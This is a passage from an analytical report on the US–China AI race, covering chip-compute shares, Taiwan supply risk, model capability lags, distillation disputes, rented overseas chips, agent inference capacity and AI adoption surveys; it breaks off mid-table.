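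The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives Epoch's yearly figures as 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's chips provide about 60% of all the compute ever supplied. A country that misses one year of purchases therefore falls far behind, but it can recover quickly if it gets a large delivery.

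Epoch's method counts chips by location, so an Nvidia chip in Johor counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it. If Chinese companies rent a fifth of the compute they use from abroad, the 10% in China is the other four-fifths, and their full share is about 12.5%. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* gives estimates by owner, but it leaves out smuggled chips and credits rented ones to the cloud company. Neither method directly measures how much compute Chinese developers can use, which matters most for judging the controls.

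The gap also depends on what the compute is used for. Epoch's figures give a ratio of about seven to one, the same as Kahl's. The Institute for Progress, like 80,000 Hours, puts the ratio at sixteen to one, but the institute's figure is for compute used to train AI.

American datasets may miss some Chinese capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's records of large computing clusters and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because Chinese companies and authorities disclose so little.

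A Chinese institute's figures instead put China ahead, with 39% of the world's computing capacity to 31% for the United States. Missing data cannot explain so large a difference from Epoch's count. If Epoch's figure for the American share is right, China would need about nine times the AI compute that Epoch counted there to lead by 39 to 31. Even the highest estimate of chip smuggling is far too small to account for that.

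The institute's figure probably includes ordinary servers and supercomputers as well as AI chips, as Chinese statistics on computing power commonly do, and China has a great many ordinary servers. China's data centres may also contain many older or weaker AI chips, which would raise its share if the institute gave them too much weight. But this could explain only part of the difference, because China received just 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same Epoch data. The 39% may be a fair estimate of China's capacity to host websites, process payments and store data, but it is a poor guide to how many large models China can train or run.

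### The lead depends on Taiwan

The United States has most of the world's AI compute but does not make most of the chips. American companies design them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company with most of its advanced factories in Taiwan, manufactures them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC makes the most advanced silicon in leading AI chips and does the packaging that joins processors to high-bandwidth memory.

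If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, the chips already in American data centres would keep working, but the supply of new ones would mostly stop. Because capacity is growing so fast, the United States would soon lose much of the growth in its lead. China would suffer too. Epoch estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the American one.

Chinese AI companies also depend on TSMC more directly. TSMC makes the chips they rent in Malaysia and some of the chips they design themselves. After BIS issued the November rule, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk.

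## What a shortage of chips does to the making of models

American companies have seven to sixteen times as much compute as Chinese ones, depending on the measure, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about half a year. Compute matters a great deal in making models, but a follower can use much less of it by learning from the leader.

### Where the compute goes

Pretraining uses a lot of compute because the model has to work through an enormous collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, developers give the model tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and the developers adjust its weights to make the successful ones more likely. Most attempts at a hard task fail, so it takes a lot of compute to produce each one that is useful for training.

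Laboratories use most of their compute on experiments rather than on the runs that produce finished models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A researcher with an idea for choosing better training data might train one small model with it and another without it, then repeat the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the gain persists. Most ideas fail these tests. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies with little compute, use much more of it on experiments than on final runs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined.

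A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer of these tests at once, so it learns more slowly what works. It may also miss the best ideas, because some improvements reach their full effect only at large scale. Epoch AI describes a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. In runs of 10^15 calculations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result. In runs 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. A laboratory that could run only the smaller test would have seen about a quarter of the advantage.

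RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run, because a company with few chips can still collect enough of them for one good model. An impressive Chinese release is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed. The controls are more likely to reduce how many ideas laboratories can try and how often they can release a major model, and they also leave fewer chips for serving users.

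### How far behind Chinese models are

The most careful public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a method from school examinations, in which a hard question tells the examiner more about strong pupils than an easy one does. For each model and each test, the index assumes roughly this relationship:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty (the capability at which a model would score 50%), and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models that took different tests.

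The lag is the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier release of the first American model that did as well. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first American model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 five months earlier. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

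Later figures are mostly a little lower, though they compare different things. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch then put Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Government testers got similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good as closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

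The smallest well-known figure for the gap comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put it at 2.7% in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). The figure is based on the Arena leaderboard, which shows people two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and a ByteDance model had 1,464. The percentage means little, because only differences between Arena scores matter. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without any change in the models.

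On the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. According to Epoch, voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini about as often, although GPT-5 mini did considerably worse on some other tests. Ordinary users often cannot tell two models apart when both are good enough for what they ask, so Arena is a poor guide to how well models do hard tasks.

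### Kimi K3 on two scales

Estimates of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the US frontier vary widely with the measure used. After Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, the model briefly ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index and first on Arena's coding leaderboard. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated its lag by two methods and got about one and a half months with the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months with Epoch's.

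The two indices differ mainly in how they weight tests. At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers are close to the frontier on both. Epoch's index gives more weight to difficulty. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

Moonshot's own results were flattering for the same reason. The company published 35 tests, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 measured vision or agent skills, and none measured cybersecurity. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), a joint American and British assessment later found K3 significantly below the latest American models in cyber capabilities. By September K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as American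 companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch index | Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models | 4 to 7 months |
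| Epoch index, scaling01's estimate | Kimi K3 with American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis, scaling01's estimate | Kimi K3 with American models | About 1.5 months |
| Arena | Best Chinese and American models, March 2026 | 39 points |

All the figures in months use public release dates, which probably makes the American lead look too short. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release their models quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason. The figures also measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Estimating how long a Chinese laboratory will need to match the current American frontier requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would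 match Mythos Preview in late December, about eight and a half months after Anthropic announced it.

### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

A simple formula shows how large a lag one should expect from a shortage of compute. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so researchers speak of effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both grow by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where g^t = R. Solving for t gives the lag:

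lag in years = ln R / ln g

Estimating g is the hard part. Epoch AI guesses that better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. If actual compute also grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, as the supply of new chips has, g is about 25, with a range of 5 to 125. The table gives the lag in months.

| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | 7 times the compute | 16 times | 100 times |
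|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 13 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 25 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 125 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

The Institute for Progress estimated that the leading American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. The formula gives the same result if g is 13, which is well within Epoch's range. The institute also estimated that distillation closes about half of that gap, or 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

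In August 2026 IFP's report on automated AI research gave different figures. It put the compute advantage at about tenfold and the actual American lead at about eight months, and cited an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. Together these imply that ten times the compute gives a lead of about 15 months, so g would be only about 6. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which puts g between about 3 and 10. These estimates all use the same basic logic, but nobody knows g well enough to predict a lag to within a few months.

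Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, even a large difference in compute produces only a modest lag. If g is 13, each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds about three months to the lead, whether the advantage grows from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. If American laboratories gave up half their compute to slow down, they would lose about three months of their lead.

The formula's assumption that both countries' methods improve equally fast is doubtful, because finding better methods takes experiments that need compute. If Chinese laboratories had to discover everything themselves, they would probably improve more slowly and the lag would grow every year. The lag has stayed roughly steady on Epoch's index, which suggests that Chinese laboratories get many of their improvements from elsewhere.

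### Efficient methods and borrowed ideas

Chinese laboratories have found ways to save compute. DeepSeek developed a form of attention (the mechanism that relates each piece of text to earlier ones) that needs much less memory. It also developed a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and scores a model's attempts at a problem against one another. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, and very tentatively guesses that OpenAI's o1, the model it was catching up with, took ten times as many.

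Scarcity may encourage such ingenuity, since a laboratory with few chips has more to gain from an unusual idea that saves compute. But American laboratories can read the same papers, and often do. Epoch AI argues that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold when both sides adopt the same improvement. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, so there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to innovate faster.

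A follower gains more from a leader's ideas than the reverse, because it can skip the failed experiments. Several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of o1's release, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on.

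ChinaTalk compares the follower to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Chinese laboratories can copy methods, and they can also buy training data and reinforcement-learning tasks for less, a few months after American laboratories paid a premium for them. This saves money rather than compute, but a laboratory short of both can spend the savings on chips.

### What distillation adds

Distillation helps a follower more than these other methods because it replaces some of the steps that need the most computation. A model that trains on a stronger model's answers starts with solutions that work, so it doesn't have to find them through many failed attempts, as it would in reinforcement learning. In a study cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000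 examples from the company's most powerful model.

The student model has to be fairly large, however. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the scores fell with size, as Epoch's figures show:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics competition problems (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
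| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation is common and often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is over Chinese companies that trained competing models on the outputs of American models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Toner (2026) described this to a US Senate committee as a breach of Anthropic's terms of service. By September, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said that Alibaba alone had exchanged 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

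The US government has taken the companies' side. The White House described distillation by Chinese entities as deliberate and industrial in scale in an April memorandum, and the FBI and two other agencies made similar accusations on 8 September. Beijing replied that many AI companies use distillation and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the campaign as a sign of American unease about Chinese open-source models.

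Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation helped them. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that a follower would need several times as much compute without it, but less than ten times as much. 80,000 Hours says the Institute for Progress's estimate is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This follows from the formula, because halving a lag has the same effect as reducing the compute ratio to its square root, here from 16 to 4. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

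These estimates probably overstate how much distillation helps. The institute estimates that the shortage of compute alone would cause a lag of 13 months and that distillation cuts it by 6.5. That already leaves about the gap that Epoch measures, with no room for cheaper data or copied methods to have shortened the lag. If those help too, either distillation saves less than 6.5 months or the shortage alone would cause a lag of more than 13. The industry estimate of seven months also comes from companies that want Washington to act against distillation.

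Evidence may come soon, because American companies have become much better at preventing distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

ChinaTalk gives several reasons to expect a smaller effect on Chinese models. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, the user can still see most of what a model does, such as which files it edits, and can run tests to check the result. Chinese laboratories also seem to have copied most in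 coding, since a MiniMax campaign focused on it accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

### The dispute over Kimi K3's chips

Chinese laboratories can also narrow the compute gap by renting chips abroad. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

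The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in much the same way, on Nvidia GB300s it used through cloud services in Thailand. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the US government does not let the company sell to China. American officials and companies also accuse Moonshot of distillation, and in September Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own users' requests to Claude. China's embassy called the accusations over K3's chips and distillation "entirely unfounded", according to Heffernan.

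Even if the White House's claim about Thailand is true, Moonshot may not have broken the law, since the IFP report gives it as an example of legal access. But K3 would then be poor evidence that Chinese companies can reach the frontier with the chips available in China. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, while scaling01 thinks Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. K3's strong results may therefore owe more to its size than to its efficiency.

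Without rented chips, Chinese laboratories would probably release major models less often. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that the gap for Chinese models could reach nine months.

Suppose a company releases a major model every six months, so its latest model is three months old on average. If a shortage of chips cut this to one release a year, the average age would rise to six months. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, the company's average lag would grow by about three months, and its lag just before each release would grow by six months.

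The lag formula predicts a smaller effect for China as a whole. Rented chips provide about a third of Chinese laboratories' compute for advanced training, so losing all of them would multiply the American advantage in compute by 1.5. If g is 13, that would add about two months to the lag. A company that depends mostly on rented chips would suffer far more.

The limits on chips and on distillation also reinforce each other. With fewer chips, a laboratory has to train smaller models, and small models learn less from a strong teacher model.

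## What a shortage of chips does to the use of models

Wide use would be a way around the chip controls if running models took far less hardware than training them. Running a model in a camera that checks parts on a production line does take far less. But an agent that works on a program all afternoon needs a lot of advanced hardware, and giving such agents to millions of workers would take a very large number of chips.

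### What a chip does when it runs a model

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides answering a request into two stages. In the first, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for each token, called the cache, so they don't have to process the prompt again. The speed of this stage depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. In the second, the chips write the answer one token at a time. For each new token they have to fetch the model's weights and the user's cache from memory, so the speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second.

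Epoch's example is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with fast links between them. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Reading them for only one user's next word would be very wasteful, but the rack can use the same reading for hundreds of users. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, Epoch calculates that each extra user makes the rack more efficient, up to about 870 users.

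The rack can share the work like this only if its memory can hold every user's cache. In Epoch's example, a cache for 8,000 tokens takes 280 megabytes. One for 262,000 tokens, a long agent session, would take about 9 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 15 such sessions after it loads the model. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes, which leaves room for nearly 70. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, as the Institute for Progress explains, so analysts count the two servers as equal when they convert them into H100-equivalents.

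Long prompts also reduce output. Epoch estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The actual drop in output is probably smaller, because Epoch treats every request as new, while an agent can reuse most of its cache.

### Why agents need so much more than chatbots

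An agent fixing a program reads files, makes a change, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again. Each step makes the history longer, and the model has to take account of that history at every later step. A single agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, according to NVIDIA. Chatbot users spend most of their time reading and typing, which leaves the chips free for other people, but an agent often pauses for only a second or so while a tool runs.

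The links between chips matter for similar reasons. Long sessions fill up the high-bandwidth memory, so operators move some caches to slower memory and then have to bring them back quickly. They may instead send each conversation to the machine that already holds its cache. SemiAnalysis therefore describes inference for agents as a problem for whole systems rather than single chips.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November 2026. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that one GB300 equals eight H200s on this index,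 though its advantage in peak arithmetic speed is much smaller.

By mid-2026, Blackwell chips such as the GB200 and GB300 provided about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50% of its peak computing power. For the same peak computing power, they therefore provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as other chips did on average. China cannot legally buy Blackwell chips, so comparing countries in H100-equivalents overstates its capacity for running agents.

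The index measures what hardware could do in theory and does not account for how good the software is. When Epoch checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 served about half as much as the index predicted.

### How many workers could have an agent

A rough estimate of what this means for a whole workforce depends on how many chips each country has, how many of them serve agents, and how many agents each chip can support.

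Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents. If the United States has 72% of them and Chinese companies have 12.5%, including the chips they rent abroad, their shares are 14.4 million and 2.5 million. Suppose each country uses a quarter of its chips to run agents for workers and the rest for other purposes, such as training, chatbots and recommendations.

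Artificial Analysis measures agents per chip by replaying recorded coding sessions and finding the largest number of agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200 on this test when DeepSeek V4 Pro writes at least 30 tokens per second for most requests. Epoch's estimates give a similar result for Blackwell. With 25,000-token prompts, 3.4 million Blackwell chips could write 6 billion tokens per second, enough for about 50 agents per chip if each agent gets 35 tokens per second.

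The figure for the H200 is much less certain. The GB300 is about 41 times as good as the H200 by NVIDIA's numbers but eight times as good by Epoch's index, which would mean about seven agents per H200. NVIDIA has an incentive to favor its newer product, but the larger gap is still plausible because V4 Pro's weights would probably fill most of the memory in an eight-chip H200 server, leaving little for serving users. The calculation below uses both figures.

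Each Blackwell chip was worth about 2.4 H100-equivalents, so 50 agents per Blackwell chip is about 21 per H100-equivalent. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's stock. Suppose that they make up the same share of the American stock, that all the chips Chinese companies rent abroad are Blackwell, which is generous to China, and that all their other chips perform like H200s.

| | United States | China |
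|---|---|---|
| All chips (H100-equivalents) | 14.4 million | 2.5 million |
| Chips running agents for workers | 3.6 million | 0.63 million |
| Of these, Blackwell | 1.44 million | 0.13 million |
| Agents, if an older chip supports 1.4 | 33 million | 3.3 million |
| Agents, if an older chip supports 7 | 45 million | 6.1 million |
| Share of workers with an agent | 21% to 28% | 0.5% to 0.8% |

The last row assumes about 160 million workers in the United States and 730 million in China. The United States could run seven to ten times as many agents as China, and because China has so many more workers, an American worker would be 34 to 45 times as likely as a Chinese worker to have one.

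The number of agents could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With 128,000-token prompts, Epoch's estimates imply only about four agents per Blackwell chip, and a smaller model would allow many more than 50. The ratio between the countries is more reliable because such errors affect both.

One agent per worker is already realistic at some American companies. An agent that writes 35 tokens per second for eight hours produces about a million tokens, roughly what Epoch estimates the average Meta employee uses in a day. Epoch also counts about 30 million software engineers worldwide. If a fifth of them are in China, even the higher estimate of 6.1 million agents would give each Chinese programmer only one and leave almost none for anyone else.

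The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad make up a fifth of the Chinese total in this example, but without them China's agent capacity would fall by 43% on the higher estimate and 79% on the lower one. The November rule on remote access could therefore harm the use of agents in China more than it harms the country's total compute.

### Signs of shortage

On 19 July 2026, three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after demand came close to the limits of its capacity within 48 hours. The company reserved all its available computing power for existing subscribers, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* reports that it promised to reopen subscriptions in batches and to sell coding use separately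 from ordinary use, so that it could match compute to demand more precisely.

MiniMax had a similar problem in March, when it announced limits on peak-hour traffic after its M2.7 model proved more popular than expected. It noticed that some of the load came from large automated jobs, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax to limit peak traffic as M2.7 model demand surges* (2026).

Prices have risen too. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 (Epoch) and $15 for K3 (Fortune, 2026). K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters, so much of the increase may reflect the cost of running a bigger model.

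American companies also run short of chips. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, and Epoch reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular can run out of capacity in any country, so the K3 episode on its own is modest evidence about export controls. But American companies can get more capacity more easily. In the spring Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is an eighth of all the compute that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, on the figures above.

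Some capacity is idle even while Chinese developers complain of a shortage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity in mid-2025, despite generous electricity subsidies. Many probably have chips unsuitable for large models, or are too far from customers. In South-East Asia, the November rule has left data centres with good chips but too few customers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

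Chinese companies have responded partly with better software. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's M4 model, released around the start of December, 50 points out of 100 and blamed its shortcomings on limited computing power. MiniMax redesigned the model so that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations, and moved some of the work to solid-state drives, which are much cheaper than high-bandwidth memory. According to *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures as more models are being trained*, in the state-run Global Times, Yan said this made the model 55 times as efficient as two months earlier.

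Moonshot also planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July, eight days after it stopped accepting new subscribers. Other companies could then run the model on their own chips, which Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes as a competitive advantage. Open weights help a Chinese model spread abroad, where cloud companies can buy Blackwell chips. They help users in China much less, because companies that might host the model there have the same trouble getting chips.

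### What a finished task costs

Chinese models are cheap despite the chip shortage. Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, over three times as much as Kimi K3. In January 2026 the older Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index.

A low price is weak evidence that a company has plenty of chips. Epoch guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price of its models as gross margin, while Moonshot sold Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. If so, the models' running costs differ much less than their prices.

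The price per token can also mislead customers, who care about the cost of finished work. Suppose one attempt at a task takes 100,000 output tokens with either model, leaving aside the cost of reading the prompt, and that K3 succeeds 60% of the time and Fable 5 90%. These success rates are invented.

| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $1.50 | $5.00 |
| Cost per finished task, without checking | $2.50 | $5.56 |
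| Cost per finished task, if a person spends $10 of time checking each attempt | $19.17 | $16.67 |

K3 is much cheaper if a computer can check the result, for instance by running a test, but Fable 5 becomes cheaper once checking an attempt costs more than $5.50. Checking usually costs less in China because wages are lower, so a cheap model that fails more often remains the better choice for more kinds of work there. This is one reason Chinese firms might reasonably want cheaper models even if they could buy any model.

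### Small models and the two loops

Much useful AI needs neither a frontier model nor a large data centre. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to the same degree as K3, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, one four-hundredth of K3's size, and runs on an ordinary graphics card. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was this size. ByteDance had adapted it from one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write captions for videos.

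The commission's paper *Two Loops* argues that such models connect two loops that improve AI. In the first, digital loop, Chinese companies publish their models, other developers adapt them and publish the results, and everyone's next model benefits. By the end of 2025 developers had made over 100,000 models from Qwen. In the second, physical loop, a factory uses a small model, the model's work produces data that nobody could collect from the web, and the data improves the next version. Small models connect the loops because the first supplies them cheaply and the second uses them.

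If this is right, American controls mostly fail to achieve their aim. They slow the training of frontier models, but a factory in Guangdong can adapt an open model and run it on hardware at the production line without advanced chips. The commission cites Nvidia researchers who argue that even in agents, small models can do most of the routine steps at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost, with a large model handling the occasional hard step.

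Small models clearly do a lot of industrial work with little compute, and export controls can hardly stop them. The claim that the benefits compound has less support. The commission's example is a Guangdong factory where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The saving is useful, but it doesn't show that the factory's data improved anyone else's model.

Factories may not want to share such data, and the commission itself reports obstacles to sharing. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". The loops also depend on somebody training large models, which developers use to make good small ones. A shortage of chips for training frontier models would therefore affect the factories eventually, though probably slowly and less severely.

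Chinese chips can also serve larger models to the public. DeepSeek now runs V4.1-Flash, one of its lighter models, for large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the model writes 138 tokens per second for a single user, and each chip brings in about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. The hardware is evidently good enough for this kind of service, so the remaining problem is how many of these chips China can make.

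### Which uses the controls restrict

The effect of the controls depends mainly on where a model runs and how long its sessions are.

| Use | Where the model runs | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Agents using the largest models, for millions of workers | Large groups of linked advanced chips | Strong |
| Popular chatbots with large models | Data centres, mostly with short prompts | Moderate, worst just after a launch |
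| Sorting documents, captions, customer service | Older or Chinese chips | Slight |
| Inspection cameras, cars and robots | A chip in or near the machine | Slight when running, larger when training |
| Choosing videos and products to show people | Data centres | Slight, since the November rule exempts it |

Cars and robots are the hardest to classify. A car has to run its driving model on board because it can't wait for a distant data centre before braking, and the chip it uses is far weaker than an H200. But developers still need a data centre to train the model on recorded driving or in simulation. The controls could therefore slow improvements in Chinese robots without stopping anyone from using existing ones.

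Uses move down the table over time because the cost of a given level of AI performance falls. Epoch found that it falls by a factor of about 13 each year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. If China's stock of chips grew by only half in a year, China could still do about 20 times as much work at that level a year later. The number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year, so on these figures a shortage of chips for any fixed kind of task would soon ease. The shortage would persist for the newest abilities, which need the largest models and the longest sessions.

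The same rate gives a rough idea of the delay. If agents become 13 times cheaper to run each year and both countries' chip stocks grow equally fast, it takes 16 to 18 months to make up the 34- to 45-fold gap in agents per worker. China could then have enough chips to give a certain kind of agent to a given share of its workers 16 to 18 months after the United States did. This estimate is shaky because Epoch measured the price of answering multiple-choice science questions, and long agent sessions may not become cheaper as quickly.

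## Which country uses AI more

The chip shortage mainly limits long agent sessions with the largest models, and China still has enough compute for hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots. Which country uses AI more therefore has to be judged from surveys and usage data, which differ widely because they cover different people and count different things as use. Microsoft, which applies one method to both countries, finds that a larger share of Americans use AI. China has more users in total and many more factory robots, and its official figures suggest much wider use than Microsoft's do.

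### People

The China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that counts the country's internet users, reported 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of China's 1.4 billion people. That population includes children under six, whom the center's telephone survey excludes. The center appears to set no minimum amount of use, so someone who has used a chatbot once may count.

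American surveys usually cover only adults. In an August 2025 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI. If all 602 million Chinese users were of working age, they would make up about 62% of China's working-age population. The true share must be lower because some users are schoolchildren or pensioners, so the two countries' rates are fairly close in these surveys.

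Microsoft estimates AI use from device activity rather than people's own reports. It analyses anonymised data from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for devices that run other software, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China and 26.3% in the United States used AI. CSIS converts these shares into 150.4 million Chinese users and 57.9 million American users.

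The American rate then rose to 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It reached 33.0% in the second quarter, when the United States ranked 21st in the world, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Info Data's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa utilizza l'intelligenza* (2026) explains that Microsoft's estimates for early 2026 count people who use AI for at least 90 minutes a month.

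| Source | Who it covers | What counts as use | Date | United States | China |
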